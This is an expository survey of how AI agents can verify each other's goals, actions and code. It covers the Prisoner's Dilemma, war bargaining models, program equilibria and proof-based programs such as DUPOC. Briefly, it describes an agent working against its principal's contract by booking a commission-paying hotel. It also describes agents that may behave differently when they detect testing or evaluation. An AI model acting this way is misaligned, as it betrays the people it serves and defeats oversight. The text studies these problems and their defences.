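# Verification and transparency between AI agents: how they support cooperation and how they can be exploited

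## What one agent can verify about another

Verification between AI agents means one AI system gathering evidence about another that the other could not easily have faked. The evidence may concern the other system's information, its goals, its next action, or the code that produces the action. The subject draws on game theory, cryptography and AI safety research. Agents acting for different people could often both gain from a deal that falls through when neither side can rely on the other. Good evidence can make such deals possible, but it can also reveal weaknesses to an opponent.

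### Agents and their principals

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, use "agent" only for AI systems that are more autonomous, self-sufficient and goal-directed than others, and they acknowledge that the line between agents and other AI systems is not always clear. An agent's principal is the person, group or other body it acts for. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, describe agents that send documents, make payments and book services for their principals. They note that giving an agent more authority makes it both more useful and more dangerous.

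Ciliberto and colleagues' main example is a family whose agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The terms cap spending at 2,000 euros, forbid sending the passport to anyone but the consulate, and rule out hotels rated below 7 out of 10. The agency built its agent and runs it for its own business, and the family cannot look inside it. The agency's agent first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The written terms alone cannot stop the agent from booking a badly rated hotel because, as Ciliberto and colleagues put it, "text cannot make it comply".

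People rely on contracts, and courts that enforce them, to deal with strangers whose intentions they cannot see. These offer weaker protection in dealings with AI agents, because the law does not generally hold an agent itself responsible for a breach. The company behind the agent may still be liable, but compensation cannot undo every harm.

The difficulty would remain even if every agent served its principal faithfully. Hammond and colleagues point out that faithful agents can still come into conflict when their principals' interests diverge. They expect most real dealings between agents to be mixed-motive, meaning that the parties' interests overlap but do not coincide. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) makes the same distinction, calling the relation between a principal and its agent "vertical" and the relation between two principals, or the agents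 that represent them, "horizontal". Verification between agents mostly concerns the horizontal relation.

### The one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma

The standard model of a deal that fails although both sides would gain from it is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose, once and without seeing the other's choice, to cooperate or to defect. Dafoe and colleagues give it these payoffs, with A's listed first:

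| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 1, 1 | −0.5, 1.5 |
| **A defects** | 1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

Suppose two agents agree to swap data files. A genuine file is worth 1.5 to the recipient's principal, and preparing one reduces the sender's payoff by 0.5. If both send genuine files, each side gains 1. If one sends a genuine file and the other sends junk, the first loses 0.5 and the second gains 1.5. If both send junk, both get 0.

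If B cooperates, A gets 1 by cooperating and 1.5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets −0.5 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. Defecting is better by 0.5 in either case, so it is also better by 0.5 on average when A is unsure what B will do. If B cooperates with probability *p*, A gets an average of 1.5*p* − 0.5 by cooperating and 1.5*p* by defecting. In game theory terms, defection strictly dominates cooperation. The same is true for B.

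A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only its own. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player could raise its payoff from 1 to 1.5 by defecting. If only one player cooperates, that player could raise its payoff from −0.5 to 0 by defecting. That leaves mutual defection as the only equilibrium, since a player who switched to cooperating would fall from 0 to −0.5. Both players then get 0, although each would get 1 if both cooperated.

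Repeated play can change this result. If the same two players meet repeatedly with no fixed end, and care enough about later rounds, a strategy such as tit-for-tat (cooperate first, then copy the other's last move) can sustain cooperation. A reputation that follows an agent from one partner to the next works in a similar way. The one-shot game models cases where neither is available, such as when two agents meet for a single transaction and their principals never deal with each other again.

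According to Dafoe and colleagues, the one-shot game can be solved by a conditional commitment, in which one player binds itself to cooperate if and only if the other does. If A makes this commitment, B gets 1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting, so B cooperates. If A committed to cooperate unconditionally, B would defect and get 1.5. More information about the payoffs would not help, since both players already know them and still defect.

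The conditional commitment works only if B has grounds to believe that A is bound by it, and A can tell before acting what B will do. People who move at the same moment can almost never meet the second condition. Programs could more plausibly meet it, which is why theorists have studied program games, where each player submits a program that reads the other's before acting.

### Four things to verify

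Private information, meaning facts that only one side knows, prevents some deals. Dafoe and colleagues imagine an investor and an entrepreneur who are each too uncertain to put money into a business, but who might find that it suits them both if they could credibly share what they know. An informed party can simply tell the other what it knows if their interests coincide, but it has reason to mislead if they conflict. The listener then needs evidence that would be too hard for a liar to produce, and the usual example is a good grade in a difficult course. Some evidence is impossible to fake. Private information about strength is also one of the causes that the political scientist James Fearon proposed for war between rational states.

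An agent may know all the relevant facts and still not know what objective another agent's choices serve. That ignorance alone can prevent cooperation in a game that Dafoe and colleagues describe as one-sided assurance. Two researchers, Row and Column, each pick problem C or problem D. Row is equally happy with either problem so long as they work together, which is worth 1 to Row; working alone is worth 0 or slightly less. Column prefers C whatever Row does. If Row doesn't know this, Row may choose D for fear that Column will, and they end up working apart, with 0 for Row and 0.5 for Column. If Row learns Column's preferences, Row can predict that Column will choose C and choose it too, and both get 1. Evidence about goals is enough to secure cooperation in this game, but it could not be in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Such evidence is hard to get, though. People probably cannot state their own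 preferences completely, so even a loyal agent may have no full account of its principal's wishes to disclose, and a party with conflicting interests will be tempted to misstate its preferences.

Predicting what the other agent will do is a separate task. In principle it is the most useful one, since a cooperative equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, and an agent that knew the other's strategy would need to know nothing else about it. But a strategy covers every situation the agent might meet, and an observer sees only the few that arise. Testing does not solve this problem. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) note that an agent tested on some inputs can still behave differently on all others, so testing deters misconduct only if the agent cannot tell a test from a real interaction.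 They connect this to the concern that current models may recognise when they are being evaluated.

One way around this problem is to check each action when the agent attempts it, instead of predicting it. Ciliberto and colleagues place a program between the travel agency's agent and the outside world. The program carries out a payment or booking only if the agent supplies a machine-checkable proof that the contract's terms will still hold afterwards. The commission-paying hotel has no qualifying rating, so no valid proof exists and the booking does not go through. The program can block the booking without information about the commission because it checks the agent's actions, not its goals. The drawback is that the parties must write their agreement as precise formal statements, and the program will enforce a mistaken clause as strictly as a correct one.

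The last thing to verify is whether the code an agent shows is the code it runs. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) gives a toy example in which two robots can read each other's source code and play a single Prisoner's Dilemma by pressing buttons. Without a check that a program's output determines which button its robot presses, the program may return "cooperate" while the robot presses "defect". Clifton calls this a credibility gap. It also undercuts other kinds of evidence, because reading an agent's code to learn its goals or next move doesn't help if a different program is in control, and past test results don't help if the owner has since replaced the agent.

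### Transparency, verification and commitment

Writers on the subject often conflate transparency, verification and strategic commitment. Transparency is how much of an agent's code, weights (the learned numbers that determine a trained model's behaviour), goals or state another agent can observe. Verification means getting evidence that the other agent could not easily have faked. Strategic commitment means binding oneself to a future action so that backing out is impossible or carries a penalty. Clifton's robots have transparency without verification, because each sees code that may be a decoy. The student's grade gives verification with very little transparency, since an employer learns that the student is able and sees almost nothing else. So does a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

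An agent can also make a commitment that other agents can't verify. Dafoe and colleagues distinguish "soft" commitment devices, such as a penalty for breaking one's word, from "hard" ones that remove the option altogether, as when an invading force burns its boats so that it can't retreat. An agent could rewrite its own code so that it always answers cooperation with cooperation. But if its counterpart can't verify the change, the counterpart's incentives stay the same and it defects.

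Transparency also comes in degrees, which Duclaux and colleagues formalize. Each player submits a program, and before acting, the program receives a belief about its opponent in the form of a probability distribution over all the programs the opponent might have submitted. Under full transparency, the distribution puts all its weight on the true program, while under no transparency it is the same whatever the opponent submits. Realistic cases fall in between. For example, an agent may be able to question another model without seeing its weights, or may know only that they both come from the same model family.

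Partial transparency helps only if what one agent sees of another would change when the other's conduct changed. Duclaux and colleagues define a player as having undetectable deviations if, whatever program it submits, it could swap in one that acts differently but looks the same to its opponent. They prove that when both players have undetectable deviations, the pure-strategy equilibria (those without randomising) lead to exactly the same outcomes as in the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that means mutual defection, however many of each other's irrelevant features the players can see.

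Transparency can also be mutual or one-sided. Using the payoffs above, suppose that A's program can read B's code, B's program cannot read A's, and both act at once. B's program cannot respond to what A submits, so A always gains 0.5 by submitting a program that defects. B expects this and defects too. Although A can read B's code, it cannot make a promise that B has any reason to believe. In the one-sided assurance game, disclosure by Column was enough because only Row had doubts about the other player. How much transparency a deal needs, and in which direction, depends on who is tempted to cheat and who is afraid of being cheated.

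### Differential development

If some of these tools do more good than others, the order in which people build them matters. In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) propose that governments and funders should, where they can, delay technologies that raise a given risk and bring forward those that lower it, whether by defending against the danger, making a risky technology safer or replacing it. (The 2024 journal version renames the idea "risk-sensitive innovation".) Their announcement, *Differential technology development preprint on the concept*, credits Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* with articulating it. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Back-fire Risks* explains the idea with fast cars and seat belts: the number of road deaths depends on which arrives first and by how long. The approach works only if people can foresee a technology's effects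 and influence its timing, and Sandbrink and colleagues conclude that both are sometimes possible. But for cooperation in particular, the Cooperative AI Foundation says it is not yet clear what to build first, and that the value of seat belts might have been hard to predict before the first crashes.

This problem is harder for verification than for seat belts, because the same tool may both help and harm. An agent that can prove it will keep a promise can often also prove it will carry out a threat, and an agent that shows a partner its code exposes that code to the partner's attacks. Which kinds of verification help cooperation more than exploitation, and under what conditions?

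## Why mutual verification was thought to favor cooperation

The argument for verification borrows from the study of war. War destroys things that both sides value, so there should usually be a settlement that both prefer to fighting. In 1995 James Fearon proposed three explanations for why rational parties still fight, and Clifton applies them to conflicts between AI systems. Each side may have private information about its strength or its willingness to fight, and a reason to misstate it. The parties may be unable to make credible promises. Or the thing they want may be impossible to divide. Verification can help with the first problem by letting each side check the other's claims about itself, and with the second by letting each side check that the other has really bound itself.

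### Bluffs and broken promises

Suppose countries A and B claim the same territory, worth 100 to each. A war would cost each country 20, and A would win with probability 0.6. Fighting is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 20 = 40 to A and 0.4 × 100 − 20 = 20 to B. Any split that gives A between 40 and 80 is at least as good as war for both countries.

Now suppose A doesn't know how strong B is. B may be strong, with the 0.4 chance of winning just given, or weak, with a chance of only 0.2, in which case war is worth nothing to it. A makes one take-it-or-leave-it demand. If A demands 80, B accepts whether it is strong or weak (assuming that B settles when it is indifferent). If A demands all 100, a weak B gives in but a strong B fights, and A ends up with 40. The larger demand is the better bet for A once it thinks the chance that B is weak exceeds two-thirds. At three-quarters, A expects 85 from demanding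 everything and 80 from the safe demand. It therefore demands everything, and one time in four the result is a war that both could have avoided. This is the trade-off between risk and reward that Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, gives as the way private information leads to war. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI with abilities as broad as a person's.)

A has no reason to believe B if it merely announces that it is strong, because a weak B would gain 20 if A believed the same announcement. Evidence that only a strong B could produce would lead A to demand 80, which would avoid war. In this example, A keeps the whole saving, because it makes the only offer and B gets 20 either way. If the two bargained on more equal terms, B would get part of the saving.

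Promises can fail even when both sides know all the facts. Suppose that A's chance of winning a war is 0.6 this year but will fall to 0.3 next year because B is growing stronger. War is worth 40 to A now but would be worth only 10 next year. B can renegotiate any split next year, and A may then have to settle for as little as 10, so A prefers to attack now. B would gladly promise A a permanent 50, since that leaves B with 50 and war leaves it with 20, but nothing forces B to keep the promise once it is stronger. Clifton suggests that B could commit not to grow much stronger, or to compensate A for its weaker position. Either commitment would prevent the war if A could verify it.

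### Simulated conflict

A territory that neither side will divide, such as a holy site, seems to leave no room for a settlement. Clifton uses an example from the political scientist Robert Powell to show that room remains. Each country can surrender or fight, and with the numbers above the payoffs, A's first, are:

| | B surrenders | B fights |
|---|---|---|
| **A surrenders** | 0, 0 | 0, 100 |
| **A fights** | 100, 0 | 40, 20 |

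Each country gets a higher payoff from fighting whatever the other does, so both fight. Suppose they have a war simulator that both trust, in which A wins 60 per cent of the runs. They run it once and give the whole territory to the simulated winner. The payoffs in the bottom right cell become 60 and 40. Each country has the same chance of getting the territory as in a war, and each avoids the loss of 20 that war would have caused.

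This works only if both countries trust the odds. If A puts its own chance of winning at 0.8 and B puts its own at 0.7, A values war at 60 and B values it at 50. No lottery can give A a 60 per cent chance and B a 50 per cent chance. If the prize is worth *d* and war costs each side *c*, a lottery that suits both exists only when their estimates of their own chances add up to no more than 1 + 2*c*/*d*, which here is 1.4. The evidence they exchange therefore only has to bring the two estimates close enough together to meet this condition, and the smaller *c* is, the closer they have to be.

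Both countries must also honor the lottery's result. The loser gets nothing by conceding, while fighting would give A 40 on average and B 20. Either loser would therefore rather fight, and if both countries expect that, the lottery changes nothing. Some commitment has to lower the payoff from fighting after a loss by more than 40 for A and more than 20 for B, and each country must be able to see that the other is bound by it. A dispute over something indivisible is therefore ultimately a problem of information and commitment. Clifton concludes that these are the two most plausible of Fearon's explanations, and one party might be able to give another evidence about both.

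### Why AI seemed well placed

People have long tried to solve these problems, and the hope for AI rests on what software can do that people can't. Clifton expects machine intelligence to change agents' ability to make credible commitments, modify themselves or build successors, and model other agents. The later essay gives examples. An AGI could let its counterparts inspect copies of it until they were satisfied they understood its commitments. Two AGIs could also build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty, which some writers call a "value handshake".

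Clifton draws on a 2010 result by Kalai and colleagues for games in which the players have no private information. If the players can make conditional commitments and base their choices on a shared random draw, they can sustain in equilibrium any outcome that gives each player more than it could guarantee itself alone and that no alternative could improve for everyone. When the players do have private information, an efficient equilibrium still exists if they can reveal it on condition that the other side accepts a particular agreement. These results show that a good equilibrium exists, but not that the agents will find it or choose it.

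Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, describe a slower way to build commitments, which they call disarmament. Before the game starts, the players take turns giving up options, and each checks that the other has done so before taking its own next step. In nuclear disarmament, both sides would like to have fewer warheads, but neither wants to get rid of its own first. The players likewise have to order the steps so that neither gains by stopping partway. Sometimes no such order exists, and finding out whether one does is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every case. If the players can also rule out randomised choices, however, they can always reach cooperation. Conitzer and Oesterheld think this suits AI, because the players could take turns adding lines of code that block such choices.

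They also answer the objection that well-designed AI would not need any of this. In their example, two agents each choose a quality level from 0 to 7 for their part of a service, and the service is only as good as the worse part. Each agent's payoff is the quality of the service plus a bonus of 4 for choosing the lower level (2 each if they tie). If both choose 7, each gets 9. But either could drop to 6 and get 10, the other would then do better at 5, and so on down. The only equilibrium is for both to choose 0, which gives each 2. The service ends up worthless even though both agents want nearly what the designers want. Each would do better if it could rely on the other to stay at 7.

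### What the agendas endorse and what they ask

Most of the researchers who make these arguments do not recommend mutual transparency outright. In the 2020 agenda, Clifton asks what policies would help greater transparency between advanced AI systems succeed, "to the extent that this is desirable". The closest Clifton comes there to arguing for early development is asking whether engineers must settle some design choices early for such systems to be able to read each other's code at all. In the later essay, Clifton says it isn't clear that designing AGIs to be better at committing and disclosing would reduce the total losses from conflict, partly because small gains in credibility could encourage threats.

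Dafoe and colleagues are more confident about cooperation in general. They discuss four kinds of cooperative capability (understanding, communication, commitment and institutions) and do not rank them. Other things being equal, they think work on cooperation should come early, because cooperation depends on vocabularies, norms and protocols, and society could get stuck with bad ones. They also warn that the same abilities can be used for coercion.

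Dafoe and colleagues' working hypothesis is that large and widely shared gains in cooperative ability do more good than harm. They reason that cooperation by definition helps those who cooperate, while gains in coercive ability tend to cancel out, much as two chess players who both train keep roughly the same chances against each other. They add that larger cooperative groups seem to have done better historically than smaller parasitic or rivalrous ones. The cancelling argument is weaker for verification than for chess because it requires both sides to improve together, and sometimes only one agent can read the other's code. Dafoe and colleagues concede that the argument works best for coercion that merely moves wealth from one agent to another. For destructive abilities they appeal to deterrence, and note that nuclear weapons have not made the world more destructive. But the absence of a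 nuclear war so far is little evidence of how likely one was.

In a seminar abstract for the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Directions in Cooperative AI* (2022), Clifton and Sammy Martin argue that the foundation should concentrate on skills that reliably improve social welfare. They treat understanding others and committing to agreements as skills that can either improve or reduce it. The foundation's course says the question of differential progress in this field has no clear answer yet. It also makes a broader claim, that almost any capability that gives an agent influence over others can serve both safety and harm. It recommends caution about advancing such capabilities while alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend) remains unsolved, because a misaligned system would be more dangerous if it could influence others well.

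Hammond and colleagues (2025) list information asymmetries and commitment problems among seven factors that raise the risks of multi-agent systems. This supports the view that these problems hinder cooperation, but it doesn't establish that verification is the best remedy.

Clifton does not rank verification above the other cooperative capabilities, and neither do Dafoe and colleagues or the Cooperative AI Foundation. If anything, the foundation's spending favors other areas. Its *Information Asymmetries and Transparency* describes hidden information as a prime cause of cooperation failure and invites work on agents that reveal and verify private information. But its *Research Grants 2025* gives especially high priority to evaluating cooperative capabilities and propensities, meaning what systems can do and what they tend to do. *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities*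 lists capabilities work the foundation wants to fund, including research into how far the beneficial capabilities can be developed separately from the others. In June 2026, the foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* named four priority areas, including stress-testing the protocols for identity, reputation and commitment that agents use across platforms.

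### Does verification favor the trustworthy?

A case for building verification before other tools needs a stronger premise than the one about war. It requires that verification help agents who keep their word but not those who don't. This is plausible, because an agent that intends to cheat has no honest evidence that it will keep its word.

The premise holds in a simple model. Suppose A can deal with B or walk away, which gives both of them 0. If A deals with a reliable B, each gets 1. If B is unreliable, B gets 1.5 and A gets −0.5. When A can't tell the two types apart, A gains on average from dealing only if more than a third of possible partners are reliable. If only a quarter are, A deals with nobody. If reliable partners can then prove their reliability without reducing their payoff, they get 1 instead of 0, and unreliable partners still get 0. If half the partners are reliable, A deals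 with everyone even without proof and gets 0.25 on average. Proof raises A's average to 0.5, leaves reliable partners at 1, and cuts unreliable ones from 1.5 to 0. Whatever the proportion of reliable partners, proof that can't be faked and doesn't reduce the prover's payoff never helps unreliable partners or hurts reliable ones.

But the model includes only proofs that B will keep a promise A wants kept. An extortionist that really will carry out a threat can prove it equally well with the same kind of evidence. Human law avoids this problem by treating promises and threats differently. People can sign enforceable contracts, but, as Clifton points out, the law typically does not let someone who makes a threat ask publicly to be locked up if they fail to carry it out. A general-purpose tool for proving what a program will do would need this distinction built in.

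Evidence about strength also separates agents by something other than honesty, so it can hurt an agent that has cheated nobody. In the territorial dispute, suppose A thinks B is probably strong and demands only 80. A weak B then gets 20. If A could see that B was weak, A would demand everything and B would get nothing.

Dafoe and colleagues ask whether some capabilities are much more useful for cooperation than for coercion, and they suggest several candidates. One is trusted hardware that can verify observations, since a faithful record is more useful to an honest party than to a liar. Another is multilateral commitment, which, like a legal contract, takes effect only when every party consents. An agent with a unilateral commitment device can bind itself to a threat without the target's consent, but a multilateral commitment would require the target to agree, which it has little reason to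 do. Dafoe and colleagues offer these arguments tentatively and without testing them. If they are right, cooperation is favored more by the rule about who must agree before a commitment binds than by the ability to verify the commitment. Even multilateral consent protects only the parties who give it. Every firm in a price-fixing agreement consents to it, for example, but their customers do not.

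### Why able agents may still fight

Clifton gives three reasons why agents might fail to use the tools in time, or at all, even if the tools turn out to favor cooperation.

One is strategic pressure early on. Several AGIs gaining power at once might not yet be able to see into one another, but could build more transparent successors. If building them is slow and difficult, an agent that stops to do it may fall behind. In the territorial example, suppose A spends a year making itself transparent while its chance of winning falls from 0.6 to 0.3. A fair lottery at the new odds is worth 30 to A, while fighting at the start would have been worth 40, so A is worse off even though transparency avoids the losses of war. Neither side would lose ground if both paused together, but each would have to be able to check that the other was keeping its promise to pause.

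Early AGIs, or the systems just before them, might also be able to start destructive conflicts before they can examine an opponent's inner workings, design a successor, or foresee the conflicts they are heading into. They would then be little better than people at solving problems of information and commitment. Of the three reasons, this one most supports developing tools early, since people could build and test them before the systems that need them exist. Early work is limited, though, because tools made for today's systems may not fit later ones.

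The last reason is that verification may take too much computation. Whatever determines whether a very complex agent will fight may be too intricate to describe briefly, and the only way to find out would be to simulate how it would act in many situations, which would take a lot of computation. Clifton's example is a meeting between large AGI civilizations in the far future. Checking that such a civilization has disclosed its real private information may be just as hard. How much this matters depends on the costs of war. If the prize is worth 100 and war would cost each side 20, a settlement is possible as long as the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to no more than 1.4, so rough evidence might be enough. If war would cost each side only 2, the limit would be 1.04, and rough evidence would often not be enough.

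Agents with good evidence can also clash because each committed to its demands before learning what the other would commit to, and the demands are incompatible. Some agents may also value conflict itself. Suppose B values each unit A loses as much as each unit B gains. The most B will let A have in a settlement then falls from 80 to 60, while A still needs at least 40. If B cared only about hurting A, it would allow A no more than 40, which is what A expects from war. Verification could show A that B is spiteful, but it would not widen the range of settlements both would accept.

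## Agents that read each other's source code

Programs that read each other's source code can make conditional commitments that solve the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) credits McAfee (1984) and Howard (1988) with first showing that such programs can cooperate. Rubinstein (1998) and Tennenholtz (2004) later reached the same result and turned it into a general theory.

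### Program games

In a program game, a program chooses each player's action, and the players receive the payoffs that the original game, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, assigns to the two actions. In the file-swapping example, each principal would write an agent, and the agents would read each other's code before each sent a genuine file or junk. The rules have to exclude programs that run forever, because a match that never ends has no payoffs.

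Tennenholtz defined a program equilibrium as a pair of programs from which neither player gains by switching to another program, which makes it a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs. If U(*p*, *q*) is A's payoff when A submits *p* and B submits *q*, the pair is an equilibrium when U(*p*, *q*) is at least as large as U(*p*′, *q*) for every program *p*′ A could submit, and the same holds for B. Unlike a player who switches from cooperating to defecting in the original game, a player who switches programs may also change what the opponent does, because the opponent's program reads the new code.

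Mutual defection remains an equilibrium even when agents can read each other's code. If both players submit programs that defect whatever they read, neither can do better by changing only its own program. Duclaux and colleagues prove that every pure-strategy equilibrium of the original game remains an equilibrium in the same way.

### Cooperating only with a copy

The simplest program that makes cooperation stable compares texts:

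```
if the opponent's source code is identical to this program's:
    cooperate
otherwise:
    defect
```

The program needs access to its own source code. The rules can supply it, or the programmer can use a known technique for writing programs that reproduce their own code.

Suppose A and B both submit this program. The texts match, both cooperate, and each gets 1. If A switches to any other program, the texts no longer match and B's program defects. A then gets 0 by defecting or −0.5 by cooperating, so switching lowers A's payoff by at least 1. The same is true for B, so the pair of programs is an equilibrium. Neither player needs to trust the other, meet it again or care about reputation.

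The weakness of this test is that it compares the programs' text, not what they do. Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that one extra comment breaks the agreement, even though it has no effect on how a program runs. If B's copy contains such a comment, each program sees a text different from its own, both defect, and both players get 0 although both wanted to cooperate. The same happens if one player writes the program in Python and the other in C++. Two strangers would have to agree on an exact text beforehand, and the code wouldn't help them choose one because any text would work equally well.

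### The folk theorem

The same trick sustains far more than mutual cooperation. A player's minimax payoff is the worst that the others can force on it when it responds as well as possible. In this Prisoner's Dilemma it is 0 for both players, since an opponent who defects leaves a player with 0 at best. Tennenholtz's folk theorem, as Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) state it in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, is that a set of payoffs can arise in a program equilibrium if and only if the players can produce it by some choice of actions, possibly random ones, and it gives each player at least its minimax payoff. (Theorists call such results folk theorems after a similar one about repeated games that circulated before anyone published it.)

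These conditions do not require the payoffs to be fair. Suppose both players submit the same text, under which B's program always cooperates and A's cooperates with probability 0.4 if the other player's text is identical, and both defect if it is not. A then gets 1.5 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.3 on average, and B gets 1.5 × 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.1. B has no reason to switch, because any other program would get it at most 0. A could lower its probability of cooperating to one-third, at which point B's average payoff would be 0.

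When agents can read each other's code, a lopsided deal can be as stable as an even one. The deal they get depends on the programs they submit. If A submits the program for a lopsided deal and B submits one for an even deal, the texts differ and both get 0. Full transparency makes their promises credible here, but it doesn't solve the problem of bargaining over which deal to choose.

### Cooperating on proof

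A sturdier program would respond to what its opponent does, however the opponent's code is written. In 2014 Bárász and colleagues published a program, based on unpublished work by Slepnev, that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. The proofs use a formal system such as Peano Arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Programs can be encoded as numbers, so a statement about what a program does becomes a statement about arithmetic. A simple routine can check each step of a proof.

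As Oesterheld notes, the 2014 version is not a program in the usual sense, because no algorithm can decide in general whether a proof of a statement exists. Critch made it one by limiting the length of the proofs, and later named it DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". With a limit of *k* characters it works like this:

```
DUPOC(k), given the opponent's source code:
    go through every possible proof of at most k characters
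    if one proves "the opponent cooperates with DUPOC(k)":
        cooperate
    otherwise:
        defect
```

DUPOC cooperates with a program that always cooperates, once *k* is large enough for the short proof to fit. It defects against a program that always defects, whatever *k* is, because no proof of cooperation exists.

Two copies of DUPOC cooperate with each other when *k* is large, which is surprising because each copy cooperates only after finding a proof that the other will. It seems that such a proof would have to show that the first copy proves that the second proves that the first proves, and so on without end. No proof of limited length could do that, so both searches should fail and both copies should defect. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) report asking about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what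 the two copies would do. After around five minutes of discussion in small groups, about 95 per cent predicted defection.

### How the circle closes

Let *p* be the claim that DUPOC(*k*) cooperates with a copy of itself. If *p* has a short enough proof, each copy will find it and cooperate, so *p* will be true. This implication follows from the program's code alone, so the proof system can prove it without first proving *p*.

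Löb's theorem, published by the logician Martin Löb in 1955, applies to claims of this kind. If a proof system can prove "if this claim is provable, then it is true", it can also prove the claim itself. The original theorem puts no limit on the length of proofs. Critch proved a version for proofs of limited length, which guarantees that when *k* is above some threshold, *p* has a proof within the limit. The argument for two copies of DUPOC runs as follows.

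1. Write a sentence S that refers to itself: "If S has a proof of at most √*k* characters, the two copies cooperate." Logicians have a standard method for building such sentences out of arithmetic.
2. Suppose S did have a proof that short. The system could then check the proof and so prove that it exists, which takes a few times as many characters as the proof itself. Combining "S has a short proof" with S gives a proof that the copies cooperate. When *k* is large, all of this fits within *k* characters.
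3. Both copies would find that proof and cooperate. So if S has a short proof, the copies cooperate. That is precisely the content of S, which means that steps 1 to 3 have proved S.
4. The proof just given works for every large *k* at once, so its length is fixed. Applying it to one particular *k* adds little more than the characters needed to write *k* down, roughly the logarithm of *k*. For large *k* the total is below √*k*. S therefore has a short proof, and by S the two copies cooperate.

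The endless chain never starts, because S refers directly to itself instead of to a proof about a proof about a proof. Critch and colleagues admit that readers may still find the argument unsatisfying, since S is hard to relate to anything the programs do, and they conjecture that a more direct proof exists.

The choice of √*k* relies on their paper's assumption that checking a proof takes only a fixed multiple of its length. Duclaux and colleagues did not need this assumption. They established a much looser bound for their own proof system, a polynomial of degree 16, and showed that the argument still holds if the self-referring sentence is allowed far fewer characters. Neither paper's theorem gives the value of *k* at which cooperation begins.

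### Why nobody can exploit DUPOC

DUPOC never cooperates with a program that defects against it. It cooperates only after finding a proof that the opponent will cooperate, and because the proof system is sound (it proves only true statements), the opponent does cooperate. This holds for every *k*, even when *k* is too small for DUPOC to prove anything, because DUPOC then defects.

Two copies of DUPOC with a large *k* are therefore in equilibrium, and each player gets a payoff of 1. A player could get more only by defecting while the other's DUPOC cooperates, which soundness rules out.

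A program gains nothing by being written to defect once it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate. Critch imagines the two programs running on computers in separate rooms and printing their answers at the same moment, so that neither printout can influence the other. Printing "defect" after finding the proof then seems to gain 0.5 at no risk. But the opponent reads the program's code before deciding, and no sound system could prove that a program with this code cooperates, so the opponent would defect.

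DUPOC also still cooperates despite the extra comment, because the comment doesn't change what the program does or prevent a proof of it. Critch's theorem covers any two programs that cooperate whenever they find a proof that the opponent will cooperate, provided that each searches long enough, and searches longer when the opponent's code is longer. The two may be written differently and have different search limits. But if a partner's code is too tangled for a proof of *k* characters to show that it will cooperate, DUPOC defects, even if the partner would have cooperated.

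### Friendly programs that defect

Critch and colleagues compare DUPOC with its mirror image, CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection"). CUPOD searches for a proof that its opponent will defect against it, and cooperates if it finds none. Because its proof system is sound, CUPOD never defects against an opponent that cooperates with it. How lenient it is depends on the maximum length of the proofs it searches. Against a program that always defects, it cooperates when the limit is 10 characters, which is too short for any proof, and defects when the limit is a billion.

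For large *k*, two copies of CUPOD defect against each other. The reasoning is the one above with the two actions exchanged, since a short proof that both copies defect would make both defect, and Löb's theorem then supplies the proof. Each copy gets 0, even though CUPOD never exploits anyone, while two copies of the more suspicious DUPOC get 1 each. Most people would expect the CUPOD pair to do better.

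Critch and colleagues draw an analogy to human institutions, which can also open their workings to each other. Two organizations may be cooperating mainly because neither understands the other well enough to predict betrayal. If both are ready to defect once they can predict it, opening their books may cause the defection they feared. Critch and colleagues conclude that institutions expecting to become more transparent should first adopt the rule of cooperating once they know the other side will. Their theorems cover only programs that search for formal proofs.

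Another of their designs, CIMCIC ("cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation from the opponent"), cooperates once it proves that implication. Two CIMCIC programs cooperate with each other, even though each seems to be waiting for the other to commit, and each also cooperates with DUPOC.

The fourth design, DIMCID, defects if it can prove that its own cooperation would be met with defection. Critch and colleagues posed its match against a program that always cooperates as an easy exercise and gave mutual cooperation as the answer. Duclaux and colleagues show that this answer is wrong, which suggests that intuition is unreliable here even for specialists judging a program of about six lines. The statement "If DIMCID cooperates, the opponent defects" is logically true whenever DIMCID does not cooperate. A proof that DIMCID defects would therefore also prove this statement and make DIMCID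 defect. By Löb's theorem such a proof exists, so with a large enough limit on its proof search DIMCID defects against every program, even one that always cooperates.

### DUPOC against CUPOD

Critch and colleagues conjectured that DUPOC would defect and CUPOD would cooperate when the two meet, but they left the question open. The conjecture would follow if the programs had to take opposite actions, since DUPOC cannot be the one that gets exploited. The programs are mirror images, but that does not guarantee opposite actions, because exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" in a program's code does not exchange them inside the proof system that the program consults. A statement about cooperating might have a proof of just under *k* characters while its mirror image needs slightly more.

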